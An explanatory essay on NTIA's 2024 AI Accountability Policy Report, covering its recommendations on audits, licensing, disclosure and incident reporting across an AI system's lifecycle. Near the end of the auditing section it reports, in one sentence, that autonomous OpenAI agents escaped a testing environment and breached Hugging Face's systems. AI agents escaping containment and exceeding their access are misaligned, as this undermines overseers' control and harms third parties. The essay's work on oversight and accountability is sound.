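# NTIA's 2024 AI Accountability Policy Report on evaluating and monitoring AI systems across their lifecycle

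## How the report came about and why it covers the whole life of an AI system

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. On 27 March 2024 it released its *AI Accountability Policy Report*, a study of how the federal government could hold to account the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the organisations that use them. Ellen P. Goodman was the principal author. NTIA used "accountability" to mean both that a company must be able to assure outsiders that its system deserves their trust and that it must face consequences if the system does not deserve it.

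NTIA does not regulate AI and cannot order a company to test a model or withdraw a product. All eight recommendations in its report are nonbinding advice to federal agencies or to the federal government as a whole, so it matters a good deal whether NTIA wrote "should", "may" or "could".

### The Request for Comment

The inquiry began on 13 April 2023, when NTIA published a Request for Comment (RFC) in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal. NTIA asked the public 34 questions about AI assurance, the practice of giving outsiders reliable evidence that a system is legal, effective, safe and otherwise trustworthy. The questions ranged from what audits are for to what they cost and who should pay for them. Comments were due by 12 June, and NTIA said it would draw on them in a report.

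Two of the questions bear on the later argument about timing. Question 15 asked where accountability efforts should concentrate in the value chain, the sequence of data suppliers, developers and customers through which an AI product passes. Question 16 asked at what stage audits should happen, how often, and how to make "continuous auditing" work in practice. NTIA had already explained in the notice that it found timing difficult because when someone examines a system affects which questions the examination can answer, and for whom. For instance, an audit of a medical tool's training data cannot show how nurses will use the tool on a busy ward.

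While NTIA was drafting the report, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI developers in July and September 2023. The developers promised, among other things, to red-team their models, which means having testers attack them to find weaknesses. On 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. The order required developers of certain models more capable than any yet released to disclose information to the government. It also assigned work on testing and evaluation to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. NTIA wrote its recommendations with these policies in mind. Some of them elaborate on themes in the order, and the first names NIST's tasks under it, so the report lost part of its basis when President Trump revoked the order in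 January 2025.

### Who answered, and how far they agreed

The docket, the public file of comments, holds over 1,440 unique submissions by Goodman's count, and an NTIA employee read every one. Individuals wrote about 1,250 of them, and organisations or people writing in an institutional role wrote about 175. Of those 175, roughly 48% (about 84 comments) came from industry and its trade associations, 37% (about 65) from advocacy nonprofits, and 15% (about 26) from academic and other research bodies.

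Staff at Imbue, an AI company that had filed its own comment, sorted the same docket for *Where are the good policy ideas?* and counted 83 corporations and industry groups, 76 nonprofits, 27 academic groups and 1,262 individuals. Industry made up closer to 45% of the organisations in their count, a small difference from NTIA's that probably comes from classifying some commenters differently.

The individuals and the organisations raised different concerns. About 47% of the individuals, nearly 600 people, objected that generative AI was taking in copyrighted works without the owners' consent, payment or credit. Others feared that malicious people would exploit AI, or doubted the credibility of AI developers and policymakers. NTIA largely set copyright aside because the Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office had their own inquiries. That division of labour is defensible, but it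 leaves the most common complaint in the docket without its own recommendation.

The individual comments are not a representative poll of the public. For *The need for trust*, Imbue's staff had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each comment and checked its answers against human ones. Three quarters of the individuals wanted regulation, but 21% described themselves as artists, compared with 1.6% of the US workforce. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied NTIA's next AI consultation, on models whose weights are openly available. It drew only 326 comments, and they argue that officials had done too little to reach a broad public. The accountability consultation drew more than four times as many, but that was still a tiny number compared with the population NTIA was meant to hear from.

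The report's claims of agreement need more careful reading than its count of commenters. NTIA's chapter on common ground, also published online as *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024), covers what it calls "significant plurality (if not majority) sentiments", but gives no tally for most of them. A plurality is only the largest bloc, which may be small if most commenters skipped the question, as the RFC allowed. NTIA evidently could tally responses, since it reports that more than 90% of the organisations mentioned the importance of privacy and data protection. For matching scrutiny to risk, or following a system through its whole life, it cites only "many commenters" and footnotes some examples.

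In this report, "commenters agreed" means that NTIA's staff saw the view often, from more than one kind of organisation, not that a majority held it. Commenters who agreed on a general point could still disagree about what to do. Imbue found that companies generally pushed for self-regulation, while nonprofits and academics insisted on enforceable legal standards. This split extended to whether audits should be mandatory.

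Counting the eighty-odd industry comments and sixty-odd nonprofit ones would also have shown little about the quality of their arguments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments from 40 federal consultations on AI. At equal length, businesses offered less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

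### The accountability chain and the eight recommendations

NTIA organises its approach as a chain with three links. The first is information, which consists of the documentation a company keeps about its system, the disclosures it makes and the access it gives to outsiders. The second is evaluation, which uses that information. An evaluation is independent when someone outside the company that developed or deployed the system carries it out. It may be an audit, which checks the system or its governance against the company's claims or set criteria, or it may be red-teaming. In the third link, courts, regulators and customers can act on the findings through liability, enforcement or the decision to buy elsewhere.

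NTIA calls the material in the first two links "accountability inputs". Goodman gives the example of a policy that promotes disclosure of training data and performance limits for high-risk systems, those judged likely to harm people's rights or safety. Such a policy holds nobody to account by itself, because a developer could publish an embarrassing document and carry on as before. The disclosure starts to matter when a regulator uses it to open a case, a court admits it as evidence, or a hospital reads it and cancels an order. This reasoning rests on a definition that Goodman cites from Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, who describe accountability as a relation between an agent, which must justify its conduct, and a forum, which questions the agent and passes judgment.

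NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, drew a comparison with the audit of company accounts, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA wants 'the whole lifecycle of accountability' to assess AI systems*. The comparison fits the chain well, since an auditor's opinion has force largely because investors and regulators rely on it.

Accountability can fail at the first step. CDT (2023), a comment from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, gives the example of employers who screen job applications with automated tools. Rejected applicants may learn only the outcome, and those who don't know that software was involved are unlikely to ask for an audit of it, let alone sue.

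The eight recommendations follow the links of the chain fairly closely, though NTIA grouped them by what the government would have to do:

- Guidance
  1. Audits and auditors: agencies should work with stakeholders "as appropriate" on guidelines for AI audits and for the people who carry them out.
  2. Disclosure and access: agencies should work with stakeholders to improve standard disclosures about AI systems.
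  3. Liability: agencies should work with stakeholders on recommendations for applying existing liability rules to AI and, "as needed", adding to them.
- Support
  4. People and tools: agencies should invest in infrastructure, access tools, staff and work on international standards.
  5. Research: agencies should do and fund more research on testing, on tools for access, and on provenance technologies, which help to trace where content came from.
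- Regulatory requirements
  6. Independent evaluations: agencies should use existing or new powers to require, "as needed", independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk model classes and systems.
  7. Cross-sectoral capacity: the federal government should strengthen its ability to handle risks that cut across industries. The tasks "could include" registries of high-risk deployments, adverse incidents and audits.
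  8. Contracting: the federal government should require its suppliers, contractors and grantees to adopt sound governance and assurance practices for the AI they use in that work.

Only the sixth and eighth headline recommendations contain the word "require", and the sixth immediately qualifies it. NTIA also told policymakers to feel free to consider each recommendation separately. That is sensible advice for a divided government, but it is in tension with the accountability chain. If inputs produce accountability only when consequences follow, a government that adopts the guidance and research recommendations but not the requirements will have to rely on liability or the market for those consequences.

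### Developers, deployers and the lifecycle

The chain describes how accountability works at a given moment, and Section 2.3 of the report covers when it should apply and to whom. NTIA cites a NIST scheme that divides the life of an AI system into seven stages, from planning and data collection through training, validation, deployment and monitoring to the system's use and effects. Different people are in charge at different stages. A developer designs and builds the model, and a deployer puts it to use in a particular setting. Deployers often fine-tune a model by training it further on their own data, which also makes them developers of the version they run.

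Goodman writes that there are good reasons to place accountability on developers. They make the critical early decisions and know what went into the model, which nobody downstream can easily reconstruct. They may also be best placed to manage certain risks. A flaw in the model itself will turn up in many of the products built on it, and it makes little sense to leave each customer to discover it separately. NTIA concludes from this that some models and systems should not go into use until an independent party has evaluated them.

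But the deployer controls the context in which a system is used, and much of the harm depends on that context. CDT gives the example of a language model that invents facts, which is what a user wants when asking for a short story but could injure someone who asks a medical question. Testing the model before anyone has decided what it is for can measure how often it invents things, but not how much harm that will cause. CDT also points out that if a system keeps learning from its users' queries, the developer generally won't control those inputs.

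Goodman quotes CDT's position that audits before deployment "are not sufficient" because they may miss how a system behaves once people use it in particular contexts. NTIA likewise says that not all risks can be identified before deployment, that fine-tuning can reduce a danger or make it worse, and that people use systems in ways no one intended.

The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank on data and technology policy, made a similar observation but drew a different conclusion. In a passage that Goodman quotes, it argued that regulators should focus on operators, the parties that deploy algorithms, because "operators make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society". The Center was wary of the whole exercise. When the RFC opened, its analyst Hodan Omaar complained in *Biden Administration Should Avoid Pursuing Precautionary Rules for AI* (2023) that many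 proposals to regulate AI assume without justification that the technology is fundamentally dangerous.

The argument for focusing on operators is strong for a tool with one narrow job. A bank that uses a scoring model decides whom to score, what cut-off to apply and whether a human reviews the refusals, so a regulator who wants to change the outcome should talk to the bank. The argument is weaker for general-purpose models. An operator who buys access to one may know little about its training data and be unable to correct it. Some concerns, such as whether a model can give real help with a cyberattack, also arise before any operator has made a decision. Developers can lack information too, and NTIA had noted in the Federal Register that a developer who trains a tool on a customer's data may be unable to tell how the customer collected it. Each party lacks knowledge that the other has, which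 is a better reason to involve both than fairness is.

NTIA says "many commenters" wanted accountability to run through a system's entire lifecycle, and it cites four comments in footnote 44 to support this. One is from CDT and another is from an individual, Murat Kantarcioglu. A third is *Comments from Researchers at Boston University and University of Chicago*, in which a group that includes Robertson, Silbaugh and Van Loo asked for monitoring throughout the life of "important AI systems", a narrower request than monitoring all AI systems.

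The fourth is from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and it fits less well. ARC's evaluation team, which has since become METR (2024), examined GPT-4 before its release, so its views on testing carry some weight. On page 8 of its comment, ARC wrote that it is insufficient to test a system for dangerous behaviour only "under the terms of its intended deployment". Goodman cites this sentence twice, in footnote 41 to support evaluation before release and in footnote 44 to support accountability across the lifecycle. The reason given in footnote 44, that a system's risk profile changes with actual deployments, does not appear in the quoted words.

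The fuller quotation in footnote 41 supports the first use. ARC goes on to call for "full red-teaming", with access to fine-tuning and other specialised tools that are generally available. It wants a harder test, in which evaluators do to the model what outsiders might do to it later. This is compatible with lifecycle accountability and supports one of its premises, that systems do not stay within their intended use, but it does not show that someone must keep checking after release. If anything, it suggests that a good enough test could anticipate some of what deployers will do.

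The lifecycle claim does not depend on ARC, though, and NTIA could have cited better support from the same docket. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce* (2023) recommended repeated accountability measures across "the full development and deployment lifecycle". The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023) went further, calling for mandatory impact assessments, audits and certifications throughout the lifecycle.

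NTIA concludes that developers and deployers share responsibility for whether a system is trustworthy, and that they also "must share responsibility" for supplying the accountability inputs. Developers should therefore tell deployers what uses they intended, and deployers should tell developers how they have modified the system and how it has affected people, so that someone can adjust it. Incident reports, audits and public disclosures could convey this information and help settle who is responsible for what. Goodman does not specify how to divide that responsibility, writing that the allocations "will require attention and elaboration elsewhere".

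## Independent evaluations and audits before and after release

Even when responsibility is divided between developers and deployers, someone has to examine an AI system to find out whether it works and whom it harms. Two of NTIA's recommendations concern who should do that and when. Recommendation 1 is about guidelines for audits and auditors, and Recommendation 6 is about making some evaluations compulsory.

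### What an audit checks and who carries it out

Goodman distinguishes evaluations by what the evaluator measures the system against. One kind tests whether the system performs as the company claims, within the limitations the company has stated. The answer is often yes or no, and consumer protection law already provides a remedy when the system does not perform as claimed. In 2015, for example, the Federal Trade Commission acted against sellers who claimed their phone apps could detect melanoma from photographs of moles.

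The other kind of evaluation applies criteria that don't depend on the company's claims. It can cover only accuracy or unlawful discrimination, or it can extend to the company's governance and all identified risks.

Checking only a company's claims about its system is simpler, but it rewards companies that promise little, and a system can work exactly as claimed and still discriminate. The report is not quite consistent about whether such an audit is enough. Its chapter on evaluations accepts an audit that only checks claims. Under recommendation 1, however, audits should "at a minimum" be able to evaluate claims, and "an audit should apply substantive criteria" developed with a broad range of stakeholders, whatever the company has claimed.

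NTIA uses the word "audit" only for independent evaluations, so a company's assessment of itself does not count as one. It wanted both internal and independent evaluations. A company's own staff have the data, the code and the design history, and their methods were more mature in 2024 than those of outsiders. Independent evaluators can also use their work as a starting point. BSA, a software trade association, warned that companies forced to publish internal assessments would carry them out less thoroughly, and Goodman accepts that such pressure may be counterproductive. But people who evaluate their own product may be too lenient, and management may ignore them if they are critical. The engineers' association IEEE called self-certification by developers "a clear conflict of interest".

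### Whether to compel evaluations, and what they cost

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US trade unions, wanted mandatory audits. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted mandatory adversarial testing before release, through NIST or researchers with access to the system. GovAI, a research organisation, asked for outside audits of foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks) before and after deployment.

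The US Chamber of Commerce thought voluntary commitments were enough. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted the government to encourage self-assessment rather than impose a uniform requirement for outside audits. TechNet, a technology trade association, called mandatory independent audits premature. TechNet's objection would no longer apply once the standards and auditors existed, but the Business Roundtable's still would. BSA took a middle position, that the government should require impact assessments from developers and deployers but let the companies conduct them themselves.

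NTIA recommends requiring audits for designated high-risk AI systems and applications, "regulatory authority permitting". It reasoned that a requirement would check false claims and push companies to build better evaluation systems. Protofect, a commenter, had observed that companies have little incentive to commission outside audits unless the law or their clients demand them.

To support its position, NTIA's AI Accountability Policy Report quotes three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, as saying that any regime that "hinges on voluntary compliance" fails. But a longer extract in footnote 50 shows that the groups also distrusted frameworks that rely primarily on auditing, especially by a company's own staff or paid contractors. They thought such frameworks strengthen industry leaders and overburden small businesses. They wanted companies to prove their products harmless,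 which demands more than submitting to an audit.

The argument about small businesses is mainly about cost. The Chamber estimated "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for an audit, while the Certification Working Group, which favoured mandates for highly capable systems, called the costs modest relative to those of development. They can both be right because development budgets vary widely. A $300,000 audit would add 0.3% to the cost of a $100 million model and 30% to that of a $1 million product. Repeating the audit every year would be a serious problem for the company with the $1 million product.

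NTIA gave no estimate of its own for the costs of audits, but said they "can be managed". It relayed several suggestions from commenters for ways to reduce them, without estimating the savings. These included standards built from shared modules and "structured transparency", which lets an auditor get answers to specific questions from a company's data without receiving all of it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had listed five things that drive the cost, including technical, legal and social expertise. The price of an audit therefore depends a good deal on how many people are qualified to do it.

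### Licensing before release

A certification is a statement by an independent body that a system has met pre-established criteria. A voluntary certification helps customers choose, but one that the law requires before release is a licence.

Some companies that would need such licences supported requiring them. OpenAI supported licensing for future generations of the most capable foundation models, but generally preferred voluntary commitments on pre-deployment testing. Microsoft envisaged advance notice of large training runs and extensive testing by internal and external experts before release. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, proposed certification covering information security, safety culture and technical safety.

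Engine, which represents start-ups, predicted that licensing would create a "regulatory moat" around established companies. Generally Intelligent, the AI company since renamed Imbue, argued that licensing "at this stage" would hurt new entrants and that other policies could achieve the same goals. Suspicion is fair when OpenAI and Microsoft ask for a requirement they could easily meet. But the Center for AI Safety, which had no AI product to protect, also supported licensing, and a requirement limited to the most capable models would not apply to most start-ups.

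The International Center for Law & Economics raised a less prominent objection, that licensing could delay the correction of errors in products already in use. If every repaired version needs new permission, licensing delays the repairs that monitoring after release should prompt. Regulators could exempt minor fixes, but they would then have to define "minor", which is hard when a small change can alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways.

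NTIA thought certifying every AI system was impractical and said the benefits of proof before release had to be balanced against easy entry to the market. It neither endorsed nor rejected a licence for the most capable models.

### Standards, auditors and audit-washing

Auditors also need to know what to measure. The accounting firm PwC commented that the word "audit" means little without generally accepted standards. Some of the missing standards are technical, but others involve decisions about values. CDT gave the example of a bias audit, in which someone must decide how much a system's performance may vary by race or gender before it counts as biased. Standards bodies hesitate to make such decisions. Goodman concludes that a standard may specify how to measure a risk, but law or regulation has to set the limit.

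Formal standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC also usually take about three years to get from proposal to publication, and NTIA calculated that buying the standards commenters had cited would cost over $1,700. Recommendation 1 is partly a response to these problems. Its guidelines would cover what an audit examines and how, and would probably include certification for auditors. Until consensus standards exist, NTIA wants auditors to "show their work" by disclosing their methods and how they judge their own independence.

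Qualified auditors were also scarce. Anthropic observed that people skilled at red-teaming mostly worked inside private AI laboratories, and a privacy professionals' association reported a "substantial gap" between demand and supply. NTIA proposed to fund training, research and competitions. But strict independence rules would disqualify many of the few people who know enough to do audits. Goodman acknowledges this dilemma but does not resolve it, hoping that there will eventually be plenty of auditors who are both qualified and independent.

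Auditors can lose independence when the companies they audit choose them. CDT warned that companies may avoid rigorous auditors and choose superficial ones. Data & Society, a research institute, suggested that someone other than the audited company pay for audits. ForHumanity, a nonprofit that provides AI audit services, wanted to borrow the legal definition of independence from financial auditing and make auditors liable for false assurance. NTIA favoured professional standards and said transparency about an audit's methods and goals might be the most important check on its quality. It also wanted the government to be able to conduct evaluations itself as a backstop.

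In a 2023 article, Goodman and Julia Trehu had already warned of "audit-washing", the use of weak audit criteria to misrepresent a system's characteristics, performance or risks. Every statement in such an audit may be true, because the auditor asked easy questions. Publishing the audit method lets other experts notice the weak criteria, but it will not help a job applicant or a patient much unless an expert checks.

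### Lessons from accountants and medical devices

NTIA's most complete model for AI auditing was financial auditing. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes US accounting standards, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognises. Managers certify their company's accounts and controls, and an independent auditor reviews those claims. After scandals such as Enron's collapse, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to register, inspect and discipline audit firms under the SEC's oversight.

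NTIA collected some ideas from the comments for "possible adoption" in AI. One was an oversight board to train auditors and rule on conflicts of interest. Another was a requirement that publicly listed AI companies assess their own risk controls each year and have an auditor attest to the assessment. The annual schedule is one of the few definite frequencies in the report, and it doesn't reappear in the recommendations. Davidson was more definite when he told reporters that the government could use standards modelled on the financial sector's, according to Communications Daily's *NTIA's Davidson Seeks Federal Audits of 'High-Risk' AI Systems* (2024).

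The financial audit model has weaknesses that NTIA plays down. Accountants examine a finished year against settled rules, while AI auditors must judge how a system will behave in future, often against draft criteria. Having clients pay their auditors has also gone badly wrong in finance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) cites Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Auditors of the most advanced AI developers would have only a few large clients to choose from.

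The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) matches its scrutiny of medical devices to their risk by sorting them into three classes. Most Class I devices, which carry the least risk, go on sale without prior review. Most Class II devices require notice to the FDA before sale, and most Class III devices require its approval. NTIA thought the notice requirement "could prove instructive" for AI systems of limited risk, though it might slow development. For high-risk systems, NTIA said that review before sale together with reporting afterwards "should be considered".

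This works well for a tool with one declared purpose. A general-purpose model is harder to classify because it may suggest a dinner menu to one customer and a drug dose to another. Its classification would have to depend on the use as well as the model.

### What recommendation 6 requires and leaves open

NTIA recommends that agencies use their powers, or obtain new ones, to "require as needed" independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI systems and classes of model. In the executive summary, it adds that high-risk systems "should in some circumstances" face mandatory independent evaluation, certification or both. For "some models and systems", this should happen both before release or deployment and "on an ongoing basis".

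Goodman is more cautious in Section 6, writing that it "may not currently be feasible" to require audits for all high-risk systems, because the supply of audits is immature, and that requirements "may need delayed implementation". But NTIA also expected "forcing functions", such as a legal requirement, to make that supply mature faster.

The report is weaker still on timing. NTIA says "additional consideration should be given to the necessity of" substantiating claims before release, and of other certification requirements, for certain high-risk systems or sectors such as health care and finance. It says the same of "periodic claim substantiation" for deployed systems, which would require a company to show at intervals that its product still does what the company says. This is the report's most concrete mechanism for evaluation after release, and NTIA only asks the government to consider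 it. It would also not cover harms about which the company had made no claim.

NTIA does not list which systems count as high-risk. It leaves that judgement to "holistic assessments" of the setting, though it praised the White House budget office's draft list of presumptive categories for federal agencies. Davidson told reporters that high risk would look different in each sector, according to Axios (2024). In Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024), he gave the example of systems that directly affect physical safety or health. That example does not cover hiring tools, which affect people's rights.

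NTIA also doesn't say how often "ongoing" evaluation should happen or what should trigger a new audit. Among the commenters, the firm Resolution Economics wanted an audit after every major update to an algorithm, and a group of three individuals wanted one at least every year for any system that collects data, but NTIA adopted neither proposal. It doesn't say who should pay for mandatory audits, so companies would presumably go on choosing and paying their auditors. Some of this vagueness was unavoidable in advice to agencies with very different powers, but an agency that wanted to act on recommendation 6 would have to write most of the rule itself.

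### An illustration: a hiring tool whose applicants change

The following case is invented, but the mechanism comes from a comment that Goodman cites. In that comment, the Institute for Workplace Equality explained that a hiring algorithm can become outdated when applicants differ from the employees whose records were used to train it.

A retailer buys a tool to shortlist applicants for supervisor jobs. The vendor trained it on existing supervisors, and it gives credit for unbroken recent experience. In the first year, nearly all applicants come from similar jobs. The retailer then starts advertising to people returning from career breaks, many of them women, but the software stays the same. The table applies the five headings of NTIA's audit checklist to the tool. It assumes the auditor accepts a shortlisting rate for women as low as 80% of the rate for men, a rule of thumb long used in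 US employment law.

| Checklist heading | At release | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Claim substantiation | The vendor claims similar shortlisting rates for men and women. In a trial on past applications, the tool shortlists 30% of men and 28% of women. | The tool shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women. |
| Performance to acceptable risk levels | The women's rate is 93% of the men's, which passes. | The women's rate is 67% of the men's, which fails. |
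| Data quality | The training records resemble the applicants. | The records include few people with career breaks. |
| Process controls | The retailer plans quarterly reviews, and a manager outside the project can suspend the tool. | The auditor checks whether anyone held the reviews and acted on them. |
| Communication | The vendor discloses the training data and the tool's limits. | The auditor checks whether the retailer told the vendor about its new applicants. |

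The first audit was correct. The tool would pass again if the auditor reused the old applications, so a useful second audit needs recent ones. The wording of the claim also matters. "Similar rates for men and women" is now false, but a vendor who had claimed "similar rates in our validation trial" could substantiate that every year while the problem got worse.

The process controls are the most likely way to discover the problem early, because the checklist includes periodic monitoring and remediation of new risks. But the retailer does that monitoring itself, and recommendation 6 doesn't require the outside auditor to return if the retailer skips the reviews. An agency could close this gap by requiring a new audit whenever the ratio stays below 80% for three months, or whenever an employer starts recruiting from a substantially different group.

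The second audit need not be very intrusive. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two categories, to treat two groups unequally to varying degrees. They measured how accurately a simulated auditor could estimate the gap. Sending the classifier more queries and using a larger model to analyse the answers helped more than seeing the classifier's internal workings. If the same holds for real hiring tools, an auditor would learn more from a good sample of this year's applicants than from seeing how the vendor's tool works internally. However, the classifiers were tiny, the data were synthetic, and the experiment did not involve a population that changes over time.

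### Whether the auditors exist yet

NTIA's main reason for delay was that AI auditing was immature. Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment of the most advanced AI developers as of December 2025, 21 months after the report, and found it still largely immature. Participation was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. Most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users and depended on the companies' goodwill. Assessments were one-off "snapshots", and companies frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders a chance to reassess them.

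The paper also proposes four levels of assurance. It recommends the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for advanced AI now. The second is a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two require much deeper access, and the highest would rule out significant deception by the company, but neither is technically or organisationally possible yet. Several of the paper's writers work for organisations that evaluate AI, which would gain from more demand for audits, but their admission that the top two levels are not yet possible counts in their favour.

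Their proposal also specifies when audits should happen, which NTIA did not. Aspects that change slowly, such as governance, would be assessed in depth periodically. A major release or serious incident would trigger a review, and software would continuously monitor whatever changes fast. Each audit would state the assumptions behind its findings, and the findings would lapse when those assumptions no longer held. In the hiring case, the first audit's findings would have lapsed when the retailer changed its recruitment.

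Research on auditing gives little sign that the field has matured. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing AI components that work together in one system, found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor and over 66% were concepts or proposals. A literature review can miss commercial work, but a 2026 case also suggests how limited outside investigators can be. Goyal and colleagues recount that after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached Hugging Face's systems, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

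This evidence supports NTIA's caution about the deepest audits of the most advanced developers, but it is a weak reason to delay all audits. Comparing a hiring tool's shortlisting rates, for example, requires only recent records and competent statistical analysis. The evidence also partly supports NTIA's idea of forcing functions, because nearly two years of mostly voluntary assessment had not produced regular checks after release. It is less clear whether a legal requirement would produce good auditors or only increase the number of audits.

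## Disclosures, incident databases and registries

Auditors, customers, regulators and people whom a system has turned down can judge it only on the information they have. In recommendation 2, NTIA wrote that federal agencies "should work with stakeholders to improve standard information disclosures", using existing or new powers. It thought this work could begin without legislation, though a law could speed it up. In recommendation 7, it suggested ways to collect information once systems are in use, including a national database of adverse incidents and two registries.

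### What companies publish

Goodman divides the flow of information into "push", where companies publish documents about their systems, and "pull", where outsiders get access to a system and find things out for themselves. NTIA recommended a mix, "some of which should be required and some voluntarily assumed", but did not list which should be which.

Companies mostly publish three kinds of document. A datasheet describes a dataset's purpose, contents, collection method and recommended uses. A model card, a format Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, covers one model, including its intended uses, foreseeable unintended uses and performance for different groups of people. A system card describes a whole product, which may combine several models with other software. Meta favored system cards, arguing that a card about an image classifier alone leaves out much of what matters because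 the same classifier might flag harmful posts in one product and help recommend posts in another. NTIA also liked the idea of an AI "nutrition label", a short standard summary.

Many developers were already publishing such documents in 2023, often citing Mitchell's format, but the contents varied widely. Meta listed the training data for its language model LLaMA by source, including the 4.5% that came from the code-sharing site GitHub. For LLaMA 2, a few months later, it disclosed only "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" that excluded data from its own products. OpenAI declined to give GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, training compute or training method. Google described the intended uses and known limits of PaLM 2 but gave little detail about its training data, and it had published no card for Bard, the chatbot that ran on it. BigScience, a research project, released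 a short model card for its BLOOMZ model, a detailed card for the training data and a paper on the fine-tuning.

All of these models are now obsolete, but the reasoning NTIA drew from them still holds. If a model card has no information about training data, readers can't tell whether the developer is hiding something, doesn't know, or thought it unimportant for that kind of system. Buyers can't compare two products if one developer writes about architecture and the other about testing. Goodman likens these documents to dense privacy policies, which leave the hard work to the consumer. She accepts that some of the differences may have good technical reasons, but without a common format nobody outside the company can tell which ones do. A standard form would at least make it obvious when a developer had left out information about training data.

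Because companies keep changing their systems, NTIA also wanted them to keep their documents up to date and said that outsiders' access "may need to be ongoing." It did not say how large a change should trigger a new card.

A standard form doesn't make disclosure mandatory, however. NTIA backed a NIST-led process to write guidance on baseline disclosures, and hoped that commitments from government suppliers and grantees would spread the practice. Data & Society had commented that without binding rules, documentation would stay "voluntary, scattered, and wholly unsynchronized".

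### How much developers disclose now

The best recent measure of disclosure, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), mostly supports Data & Society. It scored 13 developers of foundation models on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release. They published many test results, but no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, which makes high test scores hard to interpret.

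The fall from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates the decline in transparency. According to the Stanford HAI article *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the 2025 edition was the first to revise the index's original criteria, and it also added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But some developers did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld both in 2025.

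The rise in 2024 is more useful evidence about recommendation 2, because that year the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on public information as before. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. In 2025 several important developers, including Anthropic, did not submit a report, and the researchers had to gather the information themselves. Asking companies a common set of questions evidently produces new information, but only from those that choose to answer.

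Basic questions about disclosure were still open in September 2026. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) asked what AI companies should publish, for whom, and how to make it consistent and comparable. (Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which publishes its own recommendations on disclosure.) Their main example is Anthropic's report on threats it had disrupted, such as a surveillance system monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. The report provides the kind of information about real use that the index found scarce, but a company that reports voluntarily also chooses which cases to include.

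### Secrets, and access for researchers

Some commenters thought more disclosure would do harm. The International Center for Law & Economics warned that having to reveal data sources could expose trade secrets and have a "chilling effect". The law firm DLA Piper argued that the more bad actors know about a model, the more easily they can manipulate it, and that disclosure may infringe on privacy.

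NTIA's main answer was to give different audiences different documents. The public might get a label, experts a technical report, and the government confidential details of large training runs. This deals reasonably well with trade secrets, since regulators in other industries routinely keep them. But someone has to decide who gets which document, and a developer with that power could give its critics only the label.

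The same problem arises when researchers ask for access to the system itself. How much they need depends on what they want to find out. To check a lending tool for discrimination, a researcher may need only the inputs and outputs. To test for dangerous capabilities, ARC wanted evaluators to have far more access, enough to do whatever a thief could do after stealing the model. It pointed to the New York Federal Reserve, which places a team inside every major bank in the city.

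Goodman identifies three risks of giving outsiders access:

- Researchers may face lawsuits for breaching copyright, contracts or terms of service. Commenters proposed a safe harbour, a legal protection for research into AI risks. NTIA said only that independent evaluation "may depend" on such protection, "perhaps for researchers".
- Companies may lose trade secrets or the controls that prevent misuse. Researchers can instead query a system through a software interface without holding a copy of it, and GovAI suggested different levels of access according to how far the company trusts them.
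- People whose records are in the data, such as loan applicants, may lose their privacy. Researchers can collect less data, disguise what they keep and use privacy-protecting software.

NTIA concluded that someone needs to vet researchers before they see certain AI system components, and to monitor and limit what they do with them, but it didn't say who. In recommendations 4 and 5, it asked agencies to invest in access tools and in research on them, which would make access safer and cheaper but wouldn't require any company to grant it. The European Union's Digital Services Act had already gone further by letting researchers obtain data from very large online platforms.

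### Recording what goes wrong

Even a full and honest model card describes only what its developer expected or tested. To learn what happens afterwards, NTIA suggested a "national AI adverse incidents reporting database and platform for receiving reports". It said such a database "would be useful", which is weaker than saying the government should build one. It was firmer that the database "should include incidents, and not only actual harms", because "safe" means more than the absence of accidents.

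Suppose a recruiter using the hiring tool from the previous section notices that it has put every applicant with a career break at the bottom of the list, and reorders the list before rejecting anyone. Nobody has been harmed, but the vendor may have sold the same tool to fifty other employers whose recruiters don't check, and a database limited to harms would contain no warning for them.

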